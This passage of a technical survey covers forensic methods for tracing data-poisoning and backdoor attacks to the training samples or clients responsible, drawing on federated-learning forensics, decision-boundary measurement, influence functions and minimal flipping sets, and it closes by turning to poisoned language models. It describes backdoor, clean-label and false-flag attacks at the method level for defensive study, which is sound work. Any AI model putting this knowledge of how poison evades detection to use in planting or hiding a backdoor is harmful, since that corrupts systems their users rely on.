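- In every stored round, a malicious client's update would leave the event's loss no higher than an innocent client's would, and the loss on the comparison input no lower.
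- The loss changes in a straight line over the size of one update.
- Every client takes part in every stored round.
- The comparison input is a real example of the attacker's label, although the main experiments use random noise.

One more assumption, about how clients' data affect the model, is needed to show that innocent clients with many examples of the attacker's label score at least as highly as other innocent clients. The first assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If the loss changes linearly, the theorem only sums the same inequality over the stored rounds. It also allows the scores to be equal, so it cannot guarantee that the clusters will separate. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice, so the experiments matter more.

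The tests covered three attacks on five datasets. Most used 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. The scaling attack plants a trigger and can enlarge the malicious updates. ALIE, short for "a little is enough", also plants a trigger but chooses the updates by solving an optimisation problem. The edge attack uses no trigger and mislabels unusual inputs, such as unripe bananas labelled "cucumber".

FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 tests. It did worst against the edge attack. On CIFAR-10, it missed two of the 20 malicious clients, and on photographs of fruit, it missed one of eight malicious clients and wrongly flagged one of 32 innocent ones. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged at least eight innocent clients in every CIFAR-10 test. These results are excellent, but Jia and colleagues used only one attack event per dataset, so they show little about how much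 the results vary between events.

FLForensics did badly when the attack failed. With a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels, the attack worked 0.1% of the time, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and accused 10 innocent ones. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for attackers, who can escape only by making their attack useless. But an attacker who mainly wants to get innocent clients accused would not need the attack to work reliably. Some malicious clients also escaped even though the attack still worked. When malicious clients attacked in each round with a probability of 50%, the attack worked 54.5% of the time, and FLForensics missed two of them and accused one innocent client.

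Storage grows with the size of the model, the number of clients and the number of stored rounds. For CIFAR-10, 150 rounds from 100 clients took up 15.2 gigabytes with a network of roughly 270,000 parameters. The same 150 rounds with a language model of 125 million parameters would take up about 7.6 terabytes. For CIFAR-10, 50 rounds were enough to identify everyone correctly, while 10 led to three false accusations.

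### What each record requires

| Method | What the trainer stores | Who must be honest | What the method names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonSpot | Each sample's effect on parameter updates | Whoever trains the model and keeps the log | Samples |
| Telltale | Each sample's loss at every epoch | Whoever runs the training and keeps the losses | Samples |
| UTrace | Shortened gradients, matrices and checkpoints | Enough of the servers, the model's owners and whoever reports the failure | Contributors |
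| FLForensics | The shared model and client updates in selected rounds | The server | Clients |

UTrace scores every user against a single reported failure, so it matters who reports it. Rose and colleagues note that a malicious user could submit a false-flag event. Cryptographic commitments offer some protection because they prevent people from later changing what they submitted. FLForensics has the same weakness, since it also starts from a single misclassified input.

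In a dispute, the server in federated learning is hard to trust because it holds the only copy of the updates and could alter one to shift the blame. If each client signed its updates before sending them, an outsider could check that the server had not changed them.

### When the named contributor is a victim

Even a correct result may identify someone who did nothing wrong. Jia and colleagues use "malicious client" for both a fake client created by the attacker and a genuine client the attacker has taken over. Under this definition, a hospital whose computer an intruder controls would count as malicious. So would a data supplier whose files someone else changed before or after delivery. Gradients and losses do not show which of these cases occurred.

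Custody records, which show who held the data and when it changed, can help trace poisoned data to its contributor. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes combining cryptographic hashes, a Merkle tree and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different hash. To build a Merkle tree, the contributor hashes every sample, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Signing this last hash on delivery commits the contributor to the whole dataset. Anyone can later prove that one image belonged to a delivery of 50,000 by supplying about 16 other hashes.

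Suppose an investigation leads to a photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The investigator hashes the copy in the training set and compares the result with the hash in the signed delivery. If the hashes differ, someone changed the sample after the contributor signed it, and the investigator has reason to suspect the trainer's side. If they match, either the label was already wrong when the contributor signed, or someone had stolen the contributor's signing key. The hash has to cover the label as well as the image, because relabelling the photograph doesn't change its pixels.

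A match does not show that the contributor planted the poison. To find out, the investigator would need earlier versions of the file, logs of who changed it and when, and a record of who could use the signing key. If Monday's copy has the right label, Tuesday's has the wrong one, and the logs show a break-in between the two, the contributor is probably a victim. The contributor could have forged such records after the accusation, so they are much stronger evidence if it gave their hashes to an outside party when the records were made.

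Private and federated training make these checks harder. If a contributor to UTrace has deleted its data, a signed hash can confirm that a file someone produces is the original, but it can't be used to recover the file. In federated learning, a signature on an update proves which client's key signed it, but any evidence of tampering remains on the client's machine. For data collected from the web, the address and date of each download and an independent archive of the page could show that the poison was already online when the contributor collected it, but not whether the contributor knew about it.

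## Measuring how poison moves the decision boundary

Besides comparing gradients, an investigator can measure how far the decision boundary moves when the training set changes. If certain samples moved the boundary across an input, removing them should move it back.

### How poison turns the boundary

The clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues shows this movement most clearly. When they retrained only the last layer, the boundary rotated, leaving both the poison image and the target fish next to it on the dog side. Most of the 23-degree rotation happened in the first epoch. By the end of training, the networks misclassified the targets with a median confidence of 99.6%, so the boundary had moved well past them.

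The one-image attack worked every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. With more training images than weights, some poison might stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer, a single poison failed because the network learned to represent it like other images with its label, while the target stayed in its own class. When they used 50 varied poisons, each containing a faint copy of the target, the network could no longer separate the target from the poisons and put it in the wrong class. The boundary in image space had moved, but the last layer's boundary had hardly turned, so an investigator who compared only last-layer weights would find almost nothing. Measuring how far images are from the boundary would detect a change in either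 the last layer or the way the network represents images.

Targets that start near the boundary are easier to flip. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% for random targets.

Poison can also hold a boundary in place. In an indiscriminate attack on a linear classifier that separates coats from dresses, Hong and colleagues found that the poison consisted of three different images. Over 40 epochs, the model's predictions matched the given labels for more than 90% of the poison but less than 80% of the clean data. The boundary pivoted on the poison and hardly moved in response to the clean samples.

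### Margin and distance

Let m be the margin, the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. The distance from an input x to the boundary is roughly

d ≈ m / ‖∇ₓm‖

where ∇ₓm describes how the margin changes with each value in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. If the margin is 4 and falls by 10 for every unit the input moves, the boundary is 0.4 units away. The formula is exact for a straight boundary but can be badly wrong for a curved one.

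*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) estimates the distance without the formula. Ma and colleagues choose random directions around a sample, move along each in fixed steps until the predicted class changes, and take the length of the shortest path as the estimate. This works for any classifier, but the estimate can be far too long when the input has many dimensions. For a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, a random direction usually meets a flat boundary at 28 or more times the shortest distance, if it meets it at all. Even the best of 100 directions would typically give about 11 times the shortest distance. They tested their tool on linear classifiers, for which the formula would have given the exact distance.

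Adversarial search is more accurate because it looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) search for the shortest such change, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. Each length found is an upper limit on the shortest distance, since a better search might find a shorter change. Between these directions, they locate the boundary by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it.

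They applied this to 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the boundary was close in many directions at once. For ordinarily trained networks, the changes needed to cross it were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. Clean images in clean models are therefore normally close to the boundary, so closeness is not a sign of poisoning. The training method affected the distances much more than the network's design or accuracy did, so an investigator needs to compare a suspect model with a clean one trained in the same way.

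### A worked example on a line

A nearest-mean classifier gives an input the label of the class whose average is closer. Suppose class A has samples at 0, 1 and 2, and class B at 8, 9 and 10. The averages are 1 and 9, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 5. An attacker who wants an input at 6.1 classified as A adds three samples at 7 with the label A. The average of A rises to 4 and the boundary moves to 6.5, so the input is now classified as A.

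| Change to the poisoned training set | Average of A | Average of B | Boundary | Label for 6.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | A (wrong) |
| Remove one poison | 3.4 | 9 | 6.2 | A (wrong) |
| Remove two poisons | 2.5 | 9 | 5.75 | B (right) |
| Remove all three poisons | 1 | 9 | 5 | B (right) |
| Relabel one poison as B | 3.4 | 8.5 | 5.95 | B (right) |
| Remove the clean sample at 10 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.25 | A (wrong) |
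| Remove the clean sample at 0 | 4.8 | 9 | 6.9 | A (wrong) |

Removing the poisons one after another moves the boundary by 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.75. The first removal has the least effect because two identical poisons remain, a small example of the group effect. Finding the smallest set of samples that changes the prediction is a separate, harder problem.

Relabelling one poisoned example corrects the prediction at once, because it lowers the average of A and moves the average of B towards the input. This makes relabelling a more sensitive test than removal.

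The two clean samples show how boundary shifts can mislead. Removing the clean sample at 10 moves the boundary back by 0.25, nearly as far as removing a poison does. Removing the one at 0 moves it by 0.4, farther than removing any single poison does, but in the direction that helps the attacker. Ranking samples by the size of the shift alone would therefore put a clean sample first. Even if the ranking accounted for direction, the sample at 10 would come just behind the poisons.

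### From boundary shifts to influence scores

The influence function of Koh and Liang can estimate the shift without retraining. It predicts that deleting sample zᵢ moves the best parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, zᵢ). Multiplying this by the rate at which the event's margin changes with the parameters gives

Δmᵢ ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ̂, xₐ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, zᵢ)

Here ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters, and H is again the Hessian. A negative result means deleting zᵢ should move the attack input closer to the boundary or back across it.

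With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the event's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient is −(1 − p)∇m, where p is the probability the model gives the attacker's label. The influence score for the same deletion is therefore

I(zᵢ, e) = −(1 − p) Δmᵢ

For a single event, 1 − p is the same for every sample, so ranking samples by influence gives the same order as ranking them by how much removing them lowers the margin. If the slope ‖∇ₓm‖ hardly changes, dividing the margin change by it gives the distance the boundary shifts, which also ranks the samples in the same order.

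They can diverge in several ways:

- **The slope changes.** In the example on the line, let each class's score be minus the squared distance to its average. With all the poison present, A leads by 4 at a distance of 0.4. After two removals, B leads by 4.55, but the distance is only 0.35. The margin has grown while the input has moved closer to the boundary.
- **All the scores grow together.** Doubling every score doubles the margin and changes the loss, but the boundary stays where it is.
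- **There are more than two classes.** Removing a sample might make a fish that the model misreads as "dog" look more like a cat. The event's loss rises, but the margin between "dog" and the runner-up "fish" may not change.
- **The investigator removes several samples.** The estimate for one poison on the line is 0.25, close to the true 0.3. Adding up the estimates for all three gives 0.75, half the true shift of 1.5.

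The formula is also less reliable in deep networks. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (2025) uses influence functions to study classifiers and notes that researchers are still investigating how well these functions suit deep networks. An investigator who needs to show that the boundary moved should use the formula only to choose which suspect examples to test, then retrain without those examples and measure the change in the boundary.

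### Sparse regions near the boundary

The inverse Hessian also explains why a few samples can move the boundary a long way. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) works this out for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Each sample adds to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is now the model's probability for one of the two classes. This factor is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 for a sample that the model classifies with 99% confidence. Samples near the boundary therefore fix its position, while even many samples far away can leave it poorly constrained. Where few samples lie near the boundary, the curvature is low, its inverse is high, and one new sample has a large effect.

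Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, study this weakness from the attacker's side. They find that the sparse region between classes is much easier to change than the dense interior of a class. In their analysis, a mislabelled sample in the sparse region changed the parameters about ten times as much as a comparable sample in the interior. They report backdoors that succeed at least 90% of the time with 0.01% of the data poisoned or less, while accuracy on clean data falls by under 0.5%. In a training set the size of CIFAR-10, 0.01% is five images.

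An attack that uses only five poisoned samples is easy to miss when screening data, but it may be easier to trace by removing samples than a backdoor with 5,000 images. If the five samples cause the whole effect, removing one or two of them should make a measurable difference. But an accidental labelling mistake in the same region would also have a large effect, so a large shift is weak evidence of intent. An investigator also can't simply search near the boundary, because Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman found when developing EPIC that effective poisons need not lie there.

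### Scoring samples by retraining

Ma and colleagues attribute a prediction to individual training samples by leaving out one sample, retraining the classifier and recording how much the probability of the prediction changes. They do this for the nearest neighbours of the attacked sample and draw the results as a network of links. For every sample, they also compute the distance to the decision boundary before and after the attack, and count how many poisons an attacker would need to flip the sample's classification.

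Their tool simulates attacks so that model owners can find weak points, so the poisoned samples are known from the start. The case studies therefore show how boundary measurements look during an attack, but they do not test whether the scores would identify poisoned samples that were not already known.

Each study used 400 training samples. In one, the attack made a classifier read a handwritten 8 as a 6. It needed 14 poisoned images, equal to 3.5% of the training set, and changed the prediction for no other training digit. Afterwards, the 8 was only just across the boundary, and Ma and colleagues warn that further changes to the data could flip the prediction back. By contrast, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues had a confidence of 99.6%, so an investigator can't expect the misclassified input to be at a similar distance from the boundary in every attack.

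The other study attacked a spam filter with 51 poisoned emails aimed at one message. The number of spam emails the filter missed rose from 16 to 30. More than 20 emails other than the target changed from "spam" to "not spam", and most had been close to the boundary before the attack. Five poisons near the target affected the filter's prediction for it more than the rest did, so this method would probably rank those five well above the other 46.

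Another weakness of the score as a tracing method is that it uses the absolute change in probability, which hides whether a sample helped or opposed the attack. Keeping the sign would fix this without extra computation. The retraining time is harder to avoid. Computing how many poisons each of the 400 samples would need took about 15 minutes alone, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible for large datasets.

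### Signs of a backdoor in the finished model

Other methods examine the boundary of a trained model without removing any training data. They can show that a model probably has a backdoor, but they cannot identify which training samples caused it.

*Cassandra* (2020) is based on the idea that a backdoor brings parts of the boundary closer to clean inputs, so smaller changes to those inputs can change their predicted class. *Odyssey* (2020) uses the directions of those changes, which are more alike across inputs in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Both methods classify a whole model as backdoored or clean.

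*MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much random noise an input could take before its predicted class might change. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean images and 0.875 for images with the BadNets trigger. These results are compatible with those of *Cassandra*, because a backdoor can bring the attacker's class close to clean images while images with the trigger lie deep inside it. One trigger on traffic signs was an exception, with an average of 0.239 compared with 0.308 for clean images. MDTD flags suspicious inputs when someone submits them to the model. It could help an investigator judge whether an attack event involved a trigger, but it does not identify the training samples that taught the model to respond to that trigger.

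In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw the decision boundary on the flat plane through three clean images. Every point on the plane is an image, a mixture of the three. They extend the plane well beyond the originals, use the model to label a grid of 100 × 100 points, and colour each point by its label. The plane is a true slice through the space of images. Paiton and colleagues, who also use slices, point out that the more common projections distort distances and can put different images at the same spot.

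In a backdoored model, the regions around the three clean images usually shrink, and the attacker's label takes over much of the rest. It sometimes covers 80% to 90% of the plane. Su and colleagues turn this into two scores, each averaged over 20 planes. The area score is the share of the plane that belongs to the classes of the three images. The entropy score measures how evenly the labels divide the plane:

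RE = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ pₖ^α

where pₖ is the share of label k and α is 10. Ten equal shares give a score of 2.3, while one label with 80% of the plane gives about 0.25. Low values of either score suggest a backdoor.

For each of four datasets, the experiments used 20 clean models and 140 backdoored ones, created with seven attacks. The table gives each method's area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing), the probability that the method ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

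| Dataset | Area score, average | Area score, hardest attack | Entropy score, average | Neural Cleanse, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.892 | 0.747 | 0.890 | 0.768 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.978 | 0.902 | 0.985 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.944 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.872 |

These are good results for a method that needs only 60 clean images and the model's predicted labels. It took 36.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 243.4 for Neural Cleanse. But the main tests used 10% poison, and the method did worse at 1%. The image-warping attack WaNet made the clean regions larger instead of smaller, and the Blended attack evaded the entropy score.

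The user also has to decide how low a score must be to count as suspicious. Su and colleagues estimated thresholds from a small set of models, then tested them on models from a public collection. Accuracy was 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-100. All three figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from very few models.

A positive result from Model X-ray does not establish that the training data were poisoned, because it also detected the three attacks, out of seven, that tampered with the model or its training procedure. Model X-ray can also identify the attacker's label when there is only one, but an investigator who starts from an attack event already knows that label. Accusing every training sample with that label would be a poor substitute for tracing, because many of them could be innocent. For example, if a BadNets attacker added a trigger to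 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, drawn evenly from all classes, and relabelled them as "airplane", the airplane class would contain 5,000 poisoned images and 4,500 innocent ones.

### Following the boundary through training

In *DeepVisualInsight*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) draw the decision boundary at successive epochs, which shows when it moved, as a slice through the finished model does not. For each epoch, they train one small network to compress the classifier's representation of every image into two coordinates and another to reverse the process. They locate the boundary by blending pairs of images from different classes until the classifier scores the two classes almost equally. They also penalise sudden changes between successive maps so that a viewer can follow individual samples.

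In one case study, 10% of the CIFAR-10 images were given wrong labels. Most clean images moved smoothly into the region of their labelled class within the first few epochs. The mislabelled images stayed in the region of their original class much longer, and some crossed into the region of their assigned class only near the end of training. This difference could help find labelling errors, but neither case study in the paper involves a poisoning attack. Backdoor images would probably move differently, because models often learn a trigger early. The maps also show only that samples and the boundary moved during the same epoch. To find out whether a particular sample caused the boundary to move, an investigator would still have to remove it or compute its influence.

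Tracking progress toward the attacker's goal may be more useful than tracking the whole boundary. *MetaPoison* (2020), a paper on clean-label poisoning, compares 72 networks trained on clean data with 72 trained at each of two poisoning levels, 0.5% and 5%. The usual training and validation curves showed no sign of the poison, but the loss measured against the attacker's goal separated into three levels as training went on.

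An investigator with checkpoints can run the attack input through each one and record the margin between the attacker's label and the correct label. The margin changes sign when the boundary crosses the input. This takes one prediction per checkpoint and shows which part of the training run to examine, but it does not identify any samples. Gradient scores from checkpoints around the crossing are a sensible starting point for finding the samples that caused it.

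## Finding the smallest set of samples that flips the decision

An investigator can use boundary movement to trace an attack to the training samples that keep the boundary on the wrong side of the attack input. The usual approach is to look for the smallest set of samples whose removal or relabelling would correct the model's output. If retraining confirms the correction, the failure depended on those samples, but they may not be poisoned.

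### Testing one email at a time

RONI, the screening method that rejects samples with a negative impact, is an early retraining test. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested it on SpamBayes, a filter that gives every word a spam score, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). In a dictionary attack, the attacker fills spam with the words of a dictionary so that the filter starts blocking legitimate email.

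To test one email, RONI drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random, trained the filter on the 20 with and without the suspect email, and compared the number of errors on the 50. It averaged the results over five repetitions. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. In this small test, RONI caught every attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones.

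RONI failed against focused attacks, in which the attack emails contain words from one message that the attacker wants blocked. These emails barely reduce the filter's accuracy on the 50 test emails, because the target message is not among them. After an attack, an investigator could avoid this problem by testing on the blocked message.

That would not solve the group effect. When Nelson and colleagues added 100 attack emails to 5,000 others, with half of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. One of those emails alone would rarely have a visible effect. Similar emails can also mask each other. If 10% of the emails are poisoned, a random sample of 20 has only a 12% chance of being clean, and adding one more poisoned email to a sample that already contains some may change very little. RONI's small samples help when poison is rare, since the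 chance of a clean sample rises to 82% if only 1% of the emails are poisoned.

### The smallest set to remove

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for a whole set of samples. They use the influence function to estimate ΔPᵢ, the amount by which removing sample i would change P, the probability that the model gives one of two classes for the input in question. The formula is the earlier one for the margin, with P in place of m. The search then works as follows:

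1. Estimate ΔPᵢ for every training sample.
2. Sort the samples so that those whose removal pushes the prediction furthest towards the other class come first.
3. Add up the estimates in that order until the total would carry P across the classification threshold, usually 0.5. The samples added so far form the set.
4. Remove the set, retrain, and check whether the prediction flips.

If the total never crosses the threshold, the search fails. A refined version updates the parameters as if the set had been removed, recalculates the estimates and looks for a smaller set inside the first one. On movie reviews represented by their words, this reduced the average set from 247 to 151 of the 6,920 reviews.

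In one example, the model had wrongly classified a positive film review as negative, and removing just one training review would have flipped that decision. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs, but the training review was negative and correctly labelled.

### The smallest set to relabel

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, use the same greedy search but change labels instead of deleting samples. Relabelling a sample from y to y′ removes one loss and adds another, so the parameters shift by about

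−(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(θ̂, (x, y′)) − ∇ℓ(θ̂, (x, y))]

For logistic regression, this makes the estimated effect of relabelling 1/(1 − q) times that of removal, where q is the probability the model assigns to the sample's current label. When q is 99%, the estimated effect is 100 times as large, so relabelling avoids the low-loss penalty.

Both teams used logistic regression for two-class text tasks, representing each text either by its words or by a list of numbers from BERT, a language model. The table gives the percentage of test inputs for which each method found a set, and for which retraining then flipped the prediction. The removal figures are for the refined search.

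| Task | Text representation | Removal set found | Flipped by removal | Relabelling set found | Flipped by relabelling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Movie reviews | Words | 78 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| Movie reviews | BERT | 79 | 72 | 100 | 73 |
| Essay grades | Words | 12 | 11 | 77 | 40 |
| Essay grades | BERT | 9 | 8 | 76 | 39 |
| Hate speech | Words | 67 | 60 | 99 | 87 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 53 | 44 | 99 | 86 |
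| Tweet sentiment | Words | 99 | 91 | 100 | 75 |
| Tweet sentiment | BERT | 90 | 68 | 100 | 68 |

Yang, Xu and Yu claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training samples can always flip a prediction, but their retraining results contradict this. On the essays, about half of the relabelling sets they found did not flip the prediction after retraining. Sets of samples to remove were harder to find, but at least three quarters of them flipped the prediction.

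Smaller sets also fail more often. For tweets represented by BERT, the simple removal search flipped 73% of predictions and the refined one flipped 68%. If a set's estimated effect barely crosses the threshold, even a small error in the estimate can mean that removing the set doesn't flip the prediction, so the retraining check is essential.

To test whether relabelling finds bad data, Yang, Xu and Yu flipped 30% of the training labels and searched for sets of samples whose relabelling would correct the resulting errors. On hate speech, the average set contained 55.8 samples with flipped labels and 8.2 normal ones, a precision of about 87%. On a dataset of loan applicants, it contained 11.6 flipped and 22.9 normal samples, a precision of 34%, which is barely better than picking samples at random. They recommend relabelling because its smaller sets take less time to inspect, but on the loan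 data the refined removal search was much more precise, at 63%.

### Why the exact answer is hard to find

A greedy search can miss the smallest set even if it knows the exact effect of removing each sample. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove this for linear regression. Let h be a sample's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the sample pulls the fitted line towards itself. If the training set contains c copies of the sample, then

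(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

With five copies and an h of 0.15, removing all five has 17 times the effect of removing one. Adding up the individual effects gives only five times, so a search that relies on this sum could pass over a cluster of near-identical poisons in favour of samples with larger individual effects.

An adaptive search refits the model and recalculates the effects after each removal. In tests by Hu and colleagues on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, it found sets with more influence than those found by ranking the samples once. But it can't undo a bad first choice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three.

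They also solve one special case exactly. For a regression line with one slope, after subtracting the effects of any other variables, removing a set S lowers the slope by

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining samples)

where xᵢ is the sample's input value and rᵢ is how far its output lies above the line. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible ratio and picks the k samples with the highest xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ². It uses the ratio for that set as the next guess, and stops when the set no longer changes. Checking every set of 10 among 100 samples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, whereas each step of this algorithm only has to score the 100 samples once. But it finds the set that moves a slope the most, which is not the same as the smallest set that flips a classifier's decision.

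For classifiers, an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can change only training labels. The problem is to find the fewest changes that would let some linear classifier fit all the labels and also give the target the attacker's class. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

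The proof starts from another hard problem, picking the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. It uses a training set with one sample for each point and one for each link. Finding the fewest label changes that flip the target then amounts to solving the network problem.

Since the exact number is out of reach for large datasets, they calculate limits on either side of it:

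- **Lower bound:** they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly with an optimisation program, and add up the answers. Any classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for every part, so the total can't be too high.
- **Upper bound:** they add more copies of the target, with the attacker's label, than there are training samples, and then train a classifier. If it gives the target that label, the number of original samples it gets wrong is an upper bound. They train ten classifiers and keep the lowest number.

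On 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 11 of 1,404 labels for handwritten digits to 3,548 of 11,200 for loans. The lower bounds were much less informative, averaging below 1 on 11 of the datasets. For one version of the tweet dataset, the average lower bound was 0.32 and the average upper bound was 3,795, so the bounds barely narrow down the true number.

This definition also counts labels that no linear classifier could fit, whether or not they affect the target. For tweets represented by their words, the average upper bound on the set's size was 4,256 of 18,000 labels. Yang, Xu and Yu found that logistic regression misclassified about 30% of such tweets, so most of those 4,256 labels were probably unrelated to the target, and the set would be almost useless for identifying poisoned samples.

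The researchers also compared their upper bounds with the relabelling search of Yang, Xu and Yu, which found a set for every target on only two of the 15 datasets. When the researchers changed the chosen labels and retrained, their sets were more likely than those from the relabelling search to give the target the attacker's class on every dataset except the two versions of the essays. But their sets were often far larger, averaging 4,256 changed labels on the same tweets, compared with 216 for the relabelling search.

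### When the smallest set is innocent

In the nearest-mean example, three poisons at 7 carry the label A and pull the boundary to 6.5, so the model misclassifies an input at 6.1. No single removal corrects this, but several pairs do:

| Pair removed | Boundary | Number of such pairs | Poisons in the pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two poisons | 5.75 | 3 | 2 |
| One poison and the clean sample at 10 | 5.95 | 3 | 1 |
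| The clean samples at 9 and 10 | 6.0 | 1 | 0 |

All seven pairs are smallest removal sets. None of them contains all three poisons, and one contains only the clean samples at 9 and 10. Those two samples did not cause the failure, but removing them moves the average of B towards the input, which compensates for the poison.

Relabelling is even less specific here. Changing the label of any one of the six A samples to B corrects the prediction. Relabelling a poison moves the boundary to 5.95, while relabelling the clean sample at 0 moves it to 5.775. A search that ranked samples by this shift would rank a clean sample first.

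The same thing can happen with real data. The film review that caused an error by mentioning sex and drugs had the right label, and nobody had planted it. In the tests on handwritten digits, changing the labels of just two genuine zeros to "4" made a linear classifier classify another zero as a 4.

Yang, Xu and Yu also planted a known bias in the loan data. They gave 40% of applicants an arbitrary tag and relabelled 90% of the qualified applicants with that tag as defaulters. For misclassified applicants with the tag, on average 60% of the samples in the flipping set were planted. For misclassified applicants without the tag, the share was 23%, not far above the planted samples' share of the whole training set, which was roughly 18%.

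*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) shows that the share of flipped labels among the most harmful training images can vary greatly between datasets. For one misread handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful images had flipped labels. For one misclassified scan from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, only three of the ten did. Ten random scans would include at least three flipped labels about 32% of the time, although the paper treats three as meaningful because only 20% of the labels were flipped. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, which could make them influential without any tampering.

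An investigator with some trusted data can separate poison from clean samples by adding the suspected samples to that data and checking whether the failure returns. In the nearest-mean example, the clean boundary is at 5, and adding two of the poisons moves it to 6.2, which recreates the failure. If the investigator instead starts with the trusted data minus the clean samples at 9 and 10, the boundary is at 4.5, and adding them back moves it only to 5. The model classifies the input correctly with either boundary, so adding the clean pair does not cause the failure, even though removing it can correct the failure.

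Without trusted data, the investigator has to rely on other evidence. A sample's label may be visibly wrong, though not in clean-label poisoning. Gradients from checkpoints can show whether a sample pushed the model towards the attacker's output during training. If several attack events share a trigger, the backdoor images should keep appearing in the flipping sets, while the clean samples that compensate for them are more likely to change between events.

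To find poison outside the smallest set, the investigator can look for samples whose gradients are similar to those of the confirmed samples, then test the whole group by unlearning it. A sample mislabelled by accident could still pass all of these tests for poison.

### Convex models and deep networks

The counterfactual question has a clear answer for the logistic regression models in these tests. Their loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with a single lowest point, so anyone who fully retrains without the suspect samples gets the same model, apart from rounding. An accused supplier could check the result by repeating the test.

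The search is still approximate, even for convex models. Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression the influence function underestimates the effect of removing a sample by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the sample's leverage. For a sample with a leverage of 0.5, the true effect is twice the estimate. Retraining without a set of samples can confirm that removing them flips the prediction, but not that the set is the smallest that does so.

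The teams used BERT to represent the text but applied the search only to the logistic regression on top, so these are not tests of deep networks. The calculation would not account for poison that changes a network's earlier layers.

When every layer is trained, the loss has many low points, and the random seed affects which one training reaches. Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the flipping set may depend on the seed. The calculation can also be very slow. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for label changes that flip a neural network's prediction, and tests its own method on more than 1,100 inputs. It leaves four influence-function methods out of the comparison because they took between just under an hour and 70 hours per input on one of the datasets, before any retraining.

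A single retrained network is weak evidence, since a new seed might have corrected the output without any change to the data. Hu and colleagues therefore average the results of five networks trained with different seeds. An investigator can similarly train several networks with the suspect samples and several without them. If 19 of 20 networks make the error with the samples and only 2 of 20 make it without them, the failure clearly depends on those samples.

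## Tracing poison in language models

A language model's mistake is a passage of text rather than one label from a fixed list, as it is for a classifier. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a line that downloads a web page, and the line it writes turns off the check on the website's security certificate. The attack event is the prompt and the whole completion, although only one word of the completion may be harmful.

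Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the event's loss is a sum over tokens:

ℓ(θ, e) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the harmful completion. The gradient is also a sum with one term per token. If one token in 100 is harmful, most of the gradient comes from ordinary Python, and the gradients of ordinary Python files in the training set will align with it.

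The gradients are also very large. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so the gradients of 5,000 samples would need 140 terabytes. Investigators rarely have all the training data, either. Someone who adapts a published model usually has only the fine-tuning data, the smaller set used for the adaptation, and has to assume that the original model was clean.

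Some systems also fetch documents while answering. If one of these documents contains planted text, the investigator has to search the retrieved documents instead of the training data.

### A margin between two completions

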